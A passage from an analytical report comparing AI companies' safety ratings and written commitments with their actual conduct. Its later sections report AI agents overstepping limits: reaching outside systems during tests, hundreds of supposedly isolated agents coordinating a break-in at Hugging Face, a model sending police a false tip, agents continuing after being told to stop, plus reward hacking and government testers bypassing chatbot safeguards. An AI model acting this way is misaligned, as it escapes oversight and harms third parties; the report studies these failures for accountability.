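Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework falls far short of what SaferAI would expect from an industry with decades of practice, not that the company has dealt with a third of the risk. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. The 54% is more useful for judging what companies could do now, since at least one company has already written each of the commitments behind it. But the study did not check whether anyone keeps these commitments, so the 54% is evidence only that companies can write them.

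Some of the marks show how much the method depends on what companies write about themselves. Amazon got 74% for security measures because its framework describes them over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. Meta got 10% and xAI got 0%. These marks are good evidence that Amazon explains its security better, but they do little to show that its models are harder to steal. On whether leaders set the right tone, xAI got 50%, the same as Anthropic, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", which any company could easily write.

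The scale is also coarse. OpenAI commits to halting development at a critical level of capability if its safeguards fall short, while xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Both got 50% for their policy on pausing, even though the researchers call xAI's commitment heavily hedged.

### A ranking that depends on the weights

Anthropic narrowly came first. Its four marks of 26, 21, 41 and 49 average 34, and OpenAI's 32, 28, 38 and 35 average 33. Without the governance mark, OpenAI leads by 33 to 29. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, and OpenAI would lead if it counted for less than about 19%. A high weight is reasonable if good governance leads a company to fix its other weaknesses, but committees may be easy to set up and ignore, which would justify a low weight.

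Small disagreements about single criteria could also change the ranking. A criterion of average weight makes up one sixty-fifth of the total, so raising a company's mark on it from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about the boundaries between levels, and they publish their reasons for all 780 marks so that readers can check them. The 26-point gap between Anthropic and Cohere is far too large for such disagreements to explain.

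The AI company G42 came third with a framework that SaferAI, its examiner, had helped to write, as the researchers disclose. The help may well have led to a good framework, but it also gave G42 an advantage in knowing what SaferAI looks for.

These scores are also based on older documents. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic released a substantially different one in February 2026. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the figures here are a better guide to the method than to where companies stand now.

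### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition of its index, the fourth and latest, uses 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

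| | Overall | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms | Governance & Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
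| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so it would stay first under most weightings of them. That makes its lead much more secure than in SaferAI's study.

The letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to 2.28 in July. This lowered its grade from C+ to C, apparently because a C+ starts at 2.3. (One passage of the new edition still gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give a C.) The Institute also added two indicators and a new expert between editions, and either change could easily move an average by 0.03.

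Within each domain, each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. This lets experts count a serious problem more heavily than a formula would, but it makes the grades harder to interpret. From the same evidence, one expert might give Meta a fair grade for governance because of its written policies, and another might fail it because of how it treats critics. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

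### Existence, use and outcomes in the index

The indicators differ in how close they come to what a company does and what results from it. The Institute doesn't classify them this way, and a few could go in another row, but a rough sorting looks like this:

| What the indicator covers | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: documents, disclosures, pledges and public positions | 18 | The four parts of the framework, whistleblowing policy, signing the EU's code of practice |
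| Use: what the company does | 14 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, bug bounties, watermarking |
| How models behave in tests | 4 | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
| Harm in the world | 1 | Major incidents and the company's response |

About half of the indicators are evidence of existence, and some of these have little to do with how safely a company works. For instance, companies get credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could be very careful with its models and still disagree with that statement.

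The indicators of use are more informative, but most of the evidence for them comes from the companies themselves. In its survey answers, OpenAI lists several outside organisations that tested a recent model before release, including the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI also says it has the final say over what its own report on the model includes about their findings, and Google DeepMind says the same of its reports. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. Readers may therefore not learn everything the testers found.

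### Does the Current Harms domain measure harm?

The Current Harms domain only partly fits the Institute's description of it as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmarks, which are standard tests of, for example, how a model responds to harmful requests. Three concern safeguards: watermarks on AI-generated content, privacy, and protection against people retraining a model to remove its restrictions. One covers military work and the policies that govern it. Only the last, the record of major incidents, is about harm that people may have suffered, and it also covers how the company responded.

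If an expert weighted the nine indicators equally, the incident record would determine about 2% of a company's overall grade. The experts seem to have given the record more weight. They failed xAI in this domain after reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors, and marked Meta down partly because of a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

Incidents are closer to what the public cares about than anything else in the index, but they are hard to compare between developers. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably feature in more lawsuits than one with a million, even if it is safer per user, and the Institute doesn't adjust for this. Many of the cases are also allegations that no court has ruled on.

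Benchmarks avoid both problems because they use the same questions for every model. But a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test can still harm someone over months of conversation. One expert called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Institute accepts that the domain probably understates the harm.

A newer project tests only how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the start-up Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Two other Google models did best on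 that benchmark, with attackers succeeding less than 3% of the time. A single grade for a company would hide these differences between its models and between kinds of failure.

Even a perfect measure of current harms might reveal little about catastrophic risk, just as the injury rate at Texas City revealed little about the risk of an explosion. Watermarks and privacy controls are useful, but they don't make it harder for a terrorist to get help with a pathogen. Some companies' grades for frameworks and current harms also differ. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework but got a C- for current harms, while Meta, which has one, got a D-.

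### Scoring whistleblowing policies

Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, such as an employee reporting that her company skipped a safety test or misled a regulator.

The first indicator is transparency. A company scores lowest if it publishes nothing about its policy, higher if it publishes parts of it, and higher still if it publishes the whole text. To reach the top level, it must also publish data on how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports and whether staff trust the process. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies. Google's code of conduct describes some reporting channels, and Meta keeps its full policy internal but summarises it in a public code.

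For the second indicator, policy quality, the Institute scored 29 items from 0 to 10, drawing on an international standard, business guidelines and an EU directive. It sorted the items into five groups and gave each group equal weight.

| | Items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and access | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
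| Investigation | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Oversight and quality checks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 29 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai nothing. The top three are too close to rank. Averaging the 29 items directly, without the groups, would put Google DeepMind first, though all three would be within a tenth of a point of one another.

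Single items can be more informative than the totals. Only Anthropic and Mistral got credit for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write back and forth, and Mistral got just 2 points. In the online experiment on whistleblowers' credibility, this kind of exchange seemed to reduce investigators' distrust of anonymous reports. But Anthropic got no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind got full marks.

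The group of indicators on oversight and quality checks comes closest to measuring whether a whistleblowing system works. It covers training, outside audits and data on results, including how often reporters suffer retaliation. Three of the four leading companies scored zero on all of it, and Meta scored only for training. A zero may just mean that the Institute found no information, so a company could have excellent internal data and still score zero, though outsiders can't give credit for data they haven't seen.

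### What the companies answered

The survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing. They are about who oversees the system, which concerns it covers, whom it protects and whether investigators need management's approval. They also address anonymity, deadlines, retaliation and agreements that might keep former staff quiet. Z.ai and Google DeepMind skipped these questions, reporting no changes since the previous year.

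OpenAI commits to acknowledging a report within seven days and giving an update within 30. Its policy doesn't list misleading statements about AI capabilities among the concerns it covers, which is one reason the company scored lower on AI safety provisions. Asked about restrictive agreements, one company said its confidentiality clauses limit only public disclosure and leave staff free to go to regulators. Another said it has no such restrictions.

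Meta reported that it was still developing procedures for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its framework, but the Institute gave it full marks for protecting people who report such breaches. Under the planned procedures, all reports would eventually reach Meta's Chief AI Officer, among others. That could discourage employees from reporting concerns about the Chief AI Officer's own decisions, and Meta scored zero on having a separate channel for complaints about executives.

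The survey has no questions about how many employees know about the channel, how many have used it or what happened to them afterwards. Its results are therefore closer to what one would learn from reading a company's hotline policy than from testing the hotline, as Soltes did. California now requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, so having one will soon distinguish these companies even less.

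### Reporting culture and track record

The third whistleblowing indicator is meant to correct for this by scoring what companies have done. The Institute collects known cases of whistleblowing, retaliation, leaks, resignations over safety, and the use of non-disparagement agreements. It recommends giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies get credit for reform. The experts found that several companies' records were inconsistent with their policies, most of all that of Meta, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

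This is the best of the three indicators for judging conduct, but it depends on what becomes public. The file on Google includes the case of a sales employee who claimed the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. A tribunal later dismissed all her claims. Her case also had nothing to do with AI safety. A company as large as Google will have more employment disputes than a small start-up, whatever its culture.

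The Institute found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some of the experts saw nothing to evaluate, while others counted this slightly in the companies' favour. Like a lack of calls to a hotline, the lack of reports could mean that staff are treated well or that they are afraid to speak. It could also mean that journalists pay these companies less attention. The Institute treats few leaks as a sign that companies resolve problems internally, but strict confidentiality agreements could produce the same result.

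The Institute proposes that companies survey staff anonymously and publish the share who feel able to raise safety concerns without fear, with 70% as a minimum. At a company with few public incidents, the results could help show whether staff have few concerns or are afraid to raise them.

### Where raters disagree

Raters can rank the same two companies in opposite orders. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that also considers safety research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Institute also places Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta overall.

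Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only written commitments, and that Meta makes firmer ones than Google DeepMind about modelling risks and monitoring models after release. This accounts for much of the difference between their results and AI Lab Watch's. But they put Meta less than one point ahead. The marks for identification, analysis and treatment add up to 70 for both companies, and Meta leads only because it got 15% for governance while Google DeepMind got 12%. Such a small lead doesn't show that Meta has the better framework.

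Differences in scope can't fully explain the disagreement with the Institute either. In the domain that covers only frameworks, the Institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators and evidence and still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They may have weighted the evidence differently from SaferAI, and both companies had updated their frameworks by then.

This shared material also makes agreement between raters weaker evidence than it appears. The Institute takes some of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch as well. If all three raters rank a company highly, they may partly be repeating one another.

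A rating of something else, such as transparency, can rank companies very differently. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM came top with 95 points out of 100, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the researchers had changed the criteria, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean companies became more secretive.

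In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F, but they did not apply it to any company. One criterion, robustness, requires graders to judge whether a framework would hold up. SaferAI's 65 narrow criteria are easier to apply consistently, and its researchers expect frameworks that score well on them to do well under a broader rubric too. They may be wrong, because a company can satisfy a checklist with a weak version of each item.

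### What raters concede, and why they score anyway

Stelling and her co-authors acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for setting danger thresholds even if they are so high that a dangerous model passes, or for committing to an outside audit even if it chooses an auditor who knows little about AI. They also accept that a careful company with a short framework may score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. The Institute assumes that companies' official reports are truthful because it can't verify them, and in its findings it describes stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

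A low score is probably more informative than a high one. A company can easily write a promise that it doesn't keep, but it is less likely to omit strong safeguards it already has from a framework that customers, regulators and raters will read, though fear of legal liability gives it some reason to do so.

Several arguments for scoring hold even if the scores don't predict anything. If one company publishes a commitment, others can't easily claim that it is impractical. Naver, for example, commits to testing its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, while seven of the other companies commit to little or no regular schedule. Detailed scores also show a company what its framework lacks, and repeated scoring makes it harder for a company to weaken a commitment unnoticed.

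Scoring could also make frameworks less informative. As with ESG ratings, companies could learn what earns points, and AI developers could earn them by copying the best-scoring sentences from one another's frameworks. Transparency International kept its ratings confidential, which gave companies little reason to do this, but SaferAI and the Institute publish theirs.

Marking down vague language still seems worthwhile, because outsiders can more easily check whether a company has kept a specific promise. If Naver tests its models only once in a year, an employee or auditor could show that it has broken its commitment to test more often. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to test "as appropriate".

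## What AI developers did, compared with their documents and scores

A specific promise is more useful than a vague one only if someone checks whether the company kept it. A company that kept every promise may still have rewritten some before they became inconvenient, or may have promised nothing about the harm that then occurred. Evaluators therefore need to test separately whether a company kept its promises, whether it changed them, and what harm occurred.

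### Kept, broken and disputed promises

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which call for openness about how companies manage severe risks. It published a card about six weeks later. By then the public had been using the model for weeks, so nobody outside could have examined the test results before release. A rater who looked in September would have found a card and might have given xAI full credit, which is a good reason to record when a document appeared as well as whether it exists.

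Whether a developer has followed its own framework can depend on how the wording is read. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant those safeguards for models that can also work on their own for long periods.

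This was an allegation by a campaign group, not a finding by a court or regulator. But even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, an outsider could not have told from the framework which safeguards the model would get.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their promises to the US government. The scores varied widely, and most companies got zero for protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. But the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed.

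Some promises are so loose that a company can hardly break them. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model. xAI could therefore pass a review of whether it followed its framework, however dangerous the model was.

Adherence to a policy is more convincing when the company loses business because of it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract, which is better evidence than any sentence in a policy. But when reporters asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red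 lines because a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but it is difficult to be sure that a customer respected a limit without knowing what the customer did.

### Pledges to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic released a policy that dropped its earlier promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

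The Institute's reviewers judge that the three other leading companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened their pledges. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, for instance if one releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, in the reviewers' view, has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Google gives a reason similar to Anthropic's, that safeguards benefit society much less if only some developers apply them.

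This is a serious argument. If five companies are about equally advanced, a pause by one may delay a dangerous model by only a few weeks, and the company that pauses may be the one best able to make it safe. But the exception makes the pledge very hard to enforce, because the company itself decides whether a competitor is close behind or careless, usually from information that outsiders don't have. The exception could also apply to every company at once, with each allowed to continue because the others do, and then the pledge would not require any of them to stop.

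Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Institute points out that these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies has offered to go first, defined what would trigger a pause, or specified who would decide when it ends.

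The reviewers think Anthropic's retreat has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That is an opinion, and Axios notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can confirm that the pledges changed by comparing the old and new documents.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

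### What a score means when the company can rewrite the document

Suppose a company promises in January to pause if a model crosses a certain threshold. In March, its tests suggest that the next model will cross it. The company removes the promise in April and releases the model in May. In June, a compliance review finds no breach because it compares the release with the revised framework, even though the January promise did not predict what the company did in May.

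A developer gives up nothing by making a strong promise to pause while its models are far below the threshold for pausing, and a rater who scores its framework then will give it high marks. As the models approach the threshold, the promise becomes harder to keep and the developer is more tempted to change it. Early scores therefore probably overstate how well the developer will behave later.

An overall score can almost completely hide such a change. Under SaferAI's method, a company that scored 50% for its policy on pausing would lose only about 0.8 points out of 100 by deleting the policy, if that criterion had average weight. It could regain those points by describing its security in more detail.

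Something similar may explain why Anthropic still had the best grade for its framework, a B-, in July 2026. The Institute credits the new version with detailed definitions, an executive responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of both its risk reports and its compliance with procedures. For these reasons, someone who cares mainly about transparency could reasonably prefer the new version. But someone who relied on Anthropic to stop at a danger threshold has lost what mattered most to them, and the grade does not reflect that loss.

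Companies still need to be able to revise their frameworks, because a threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may turn out to be far too low. Openly admitting that a pledge no longer holds is better than quietly ignoring it. The reason for a change and its timing both matter. Raising a threshold because new tests show less danger is different from raising it because of a competitor's upcoming release. A rater could keep every version of a framework and note how close the company's models were to the threshold when it changed.

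### Agents that reached outside systems

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps with little supervision. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had accessed real computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

The most serious known case occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. No human had ordered the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR thought the agents seemed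 to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI attributed the incident to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued a goal in ways their developers never intended. It conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led it to respond earlier. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed.

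There was little hint of this in OpenAI's documents. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had formal incident response plans, thresholds for escalation and staff on call. It said it aimed to respond rapidly and had already withdrawn one model update worldwide after the update made ChatGPT too flattering. All of this may well have been true, but the survey answer was good evidence only of how OpenAI would respond once someone had noticed an incident. It was almost no evidence of whether anyone would notice.

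Organisations other than Hugging Face were also affected. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security controls or affected their websites in other ways. It also disclosed that its agents had accessed data from US government websites (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*).

In Meta's case, a single model changed another company's internal systems during a test. Meta said that Irregular, an independent testing firm it works with, had given the model internet access by mistake. Google and Anthropic also traced incidents to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. These errors explain how the models could reach outside systems, but not why a model that had reached one went on to exploit a weakness in it.

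*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had found a fourth case of a model entering an outside system without authorisation. A later company report covered further incidents, some on federal, state and local government websites. In one, a model that Anthropic had told to carry out online tasks sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide, falsely suggesting that it might have information. The police system flagged the tip as spam. *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* (Khaama Press) adds that, according to Anthropic, the incidents found so far had minimal real-world impact and most occurred in tests of the models' capabilities.

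The incidents range from a large coordinated break-in to a stray web form, so counting them equally would be misleading. The total is also unsettled. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

### The top four of nine

The four companies that acknowledged these break-ins also had the four highest overall grades among the nine in the Institute's July 2026 index. If any four of the nine were equally likely to be the ones that acknowledged break-ins, regardless of their grades, the chance of this result would be 1 in 126.

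A statistician would usually take such a small probability as a sign that the two are related. But we can't tell from it how they are related, much less conclude that good grades or careful policies lead to break-ins.

The amount of testing is probably the most important alternative explanation. Most of these incidents happened because a company was testing what its agents could do. Testing also raises a company's grade in the index, so a company that never runs a large cybersecurity test gets a worse grade, but it can't have an agent escape from one. OpenAI leads the index's risk assessment domain partly because it runs a broad range of tests and works with many outside testers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F in that domain.

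Capability matters too, because an agent has to be quite good at hacking to break into a well-run company, and the leading developers have some of the most capable models. They also have more money, which pays for both safety staff and huge numbers of agents.

Outsiders know about many of these incidents because the companies looked for them and reported what they found. As with calls to a hotline, a longer list can mean that a company is better at finding problems. Suppose one developer runs a million tests, agents escape in 10 of them, and the developer finds 8 of the escapes. Another developer runs 10,000 tests, also has 10 escapes, and finds only 1. The second developer's agents escape 100 times as often per test, but the first developer has eight times as many known incidents.

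However, disclosure did not follow from written policy. In its 2025 evidence, the Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but four of the five have since reported some. Pressure from governments, journalists and victims may have mattered more than written policy, since Hugging Face, for example, was unlikely to stay silent.

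The four cases were not independent, either. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes reports that incidents at three of the companies involved one contractor. If a contractor's mistakes expose all its clients at once, it makes more sense to count these three incidents as one event. The remaining coincidence, that the fourth company was Google rather than one of the other five, had a 1 in 6 chance.

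The timing also prevents a clean test of whether the grades predict anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a month after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, but Anthropic's first three cases came from tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The reviewers could not have known that models from the companies they were grading had already broken into outside systems.

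Even the companies with the highest grades did badly in the index's domain on existential safety, which covers whether a company monitors and controls its own models during internal use and is therefore close to what went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. The Institute also warned that companies were not examining the risks of internal use well enough, and that outside testing of OpenAI's models was complete only after a period of broad internal use. These warnings were sensible, but because nearly every company did badly, they would not have helped anyone guess where the first break-in would occur.

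### Incidents at lower-graded companies

The 1 in 126 figure also depends on which incidents count. The July index recorded an incident at Alibaba in which an agent acted without permission, and the reviewers thought Alibaba handled it properly.

Alibaba came up again in October. Cohere, a Canadian competitor, ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models in a cybersecurity test and found that it tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing, which the test environment blocked. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, outside researchers suspected that the model had merely learned to save files to Alibaba's servers during training. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs.

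In November the security firm NewCore said that xAI's agents on two employees' laptops had made 31 requests over five days for data in the employees' own calendar, email and work accounts. Neither employee had asked for this, and the agents continued after being told to stop, according to Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026). NewCore sells software that controls what agents can access, so it benefits from such stories. Requesting data from a user's own accounts is also less serious than breaking into another company.

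A broader definition that covers any unauthorised action by an agent would include Alibaba and perhaps xAI. The table gives the chance that the companies with incidents would rank at least this high overall, measured by the sum of their ranks.

| Companies counted | Possible sets of this size | Sets at least this concentrated | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 126 | 1 | 1 in 126 |
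| The same four and Alibaba | 126 | 2 | 1 in 63 |
| The same four, Alibaba and xAI | 84 | 4 | 1 in 21 |

Even a probability of 1 in 21 looks fairly low, but someone who chooses the definition after seeing the incidents can get a wide range of probabilities. People would have found it just as striking if the four lowest-graded companies had been the ones with break-ins, and allowing for patterns in both directions doubles each of these probabilities.

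Outsiders found the incidents at the lower-graded companies. A competitor found the October case at Alibaba, and a security firm found the one at xAI. Tencent, a Chinese company that the index doesn't grade, acknowledged unintended behaviour only after independent researchers had traced agents to its servers. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that the agents made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get data from Alibaba's map service, often to answer trivial questions such as which entrance to a zoo most visitors use. The researchers found no evidence that the agents had accessed private systems, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models. If a company has reported no incidents, that may only mean that nobody has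 investigated it yet.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when a developer publishes its model's weights. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, whose customers decide how to adapt and deploy them. This arrangement can also keep incidents off a developer's record. If a customer's agent built on a Mistral model broke into a website, the customer, rather than Mistral, would discover it and might never tell anyone.

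The incidents show that being among the best-graded companies on the index did not guarantee that a company could keep its agents out of other people's systems. It is unknown whether the best-graded companies are better or worse at this than the others. Researchers would need the number of escapes per test under similar monitoring to compare them, and no company publishes that.

### Grok and sexual images

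xAI's record looks like a case where a low grade and bad outcomes go together. In early 2026, reports emerged that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. In December New Mexico sued Elon Musk, xAI and two of his other companies, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the company ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court had ruled on these claims when the state filed them.

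xAI's F for current harms in the July index was partly a response to these images, so it can't count as a prediction of the scandal. The previous edition is a fairer test because the Institute published it in 2025. It gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth out of eight companies, above Meta and Alibaba Cloud, so someone using that ranking to guess which company would have such a scandal would not have picked xAI first.

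SaferAI's score of 5% for xAI's safeguards in 2025 was a clearer warning. But safety frameworks cover catastrophes such as biological attacks, and a company with a poor plan for those can still block sexual images of children, which requires no new science. The connection is more likely to be indirect, because the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a company without one may neglect both kinds of harm. This is a plausible explanation of one case, but testing it would require many more companies.

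Better-graded companies also face serious allegations about their products. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it removed safeguards from its chatbot over time. Companies with good grades also had safeguards that a determined user could bypass. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, a US federal watchdog, got around the protections of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. There were too few tests to rank the four chatbots.

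### Reporting policies and the treatment of staff

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

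Former employees rarely criticised OpenAI before the story came out, but the agreements made this almost useless as evidence that they had little to complain about. Fear can similarly explain why nobody calls a hotline. Outsiders could not have found the problem by reading published policies either, because the terms were in private exit papers.

OpenAI now has a published whistleblowing policy that scores well for protection from retaliation, which is an improvement on paper. The non-disparagement scandal was just over 24 months old by June 2026, so under the Institute's guidance it counts half as much as recent evidence. Discounting it is fair if OpenAI has changed, but the reviewers also cite a more recent case, the alleged firing of an executive responsible for product policy. She had reportedly opposed a planned feature. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any concern she raised.

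Meta has gone further and enforced such an agreement. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, published a critical memoir in 2025, the company went to an arbitrator, who barred her from promoting it. Meta disputes her account. Her book was mostly about Facebook rather than AI safety, and a whistleblowing policy usually protects reports to the company or a regulator, not memoirs. Meta could therefore enforce the agreement without breaking its policy. But an engineer deciding whether to report a skipped safety test may pay more attention to what happened to her than to the policy's exact scope.

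Companies with weak policies can treat people badly too. Alibaba Cloud's policy scored close to zero, and the Institute says the company has a documented case of retaliation against someone who reported a sexual assault.

The policy scores were no better at separating the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored within 0.3 points of one another, but the reviewers criticised only OpenAI and Google DeepMind for records that did not match their policies.

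## Ways to test whether a process works in practice

Documents can't show whether staff trust a reporting policy or whether an agent can get out of its test environment, so someone has to check directly. But outside checkers see only part of what happens, and the company they are checking usually chooses and pays them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

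The system had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed qualified staff, had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

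1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

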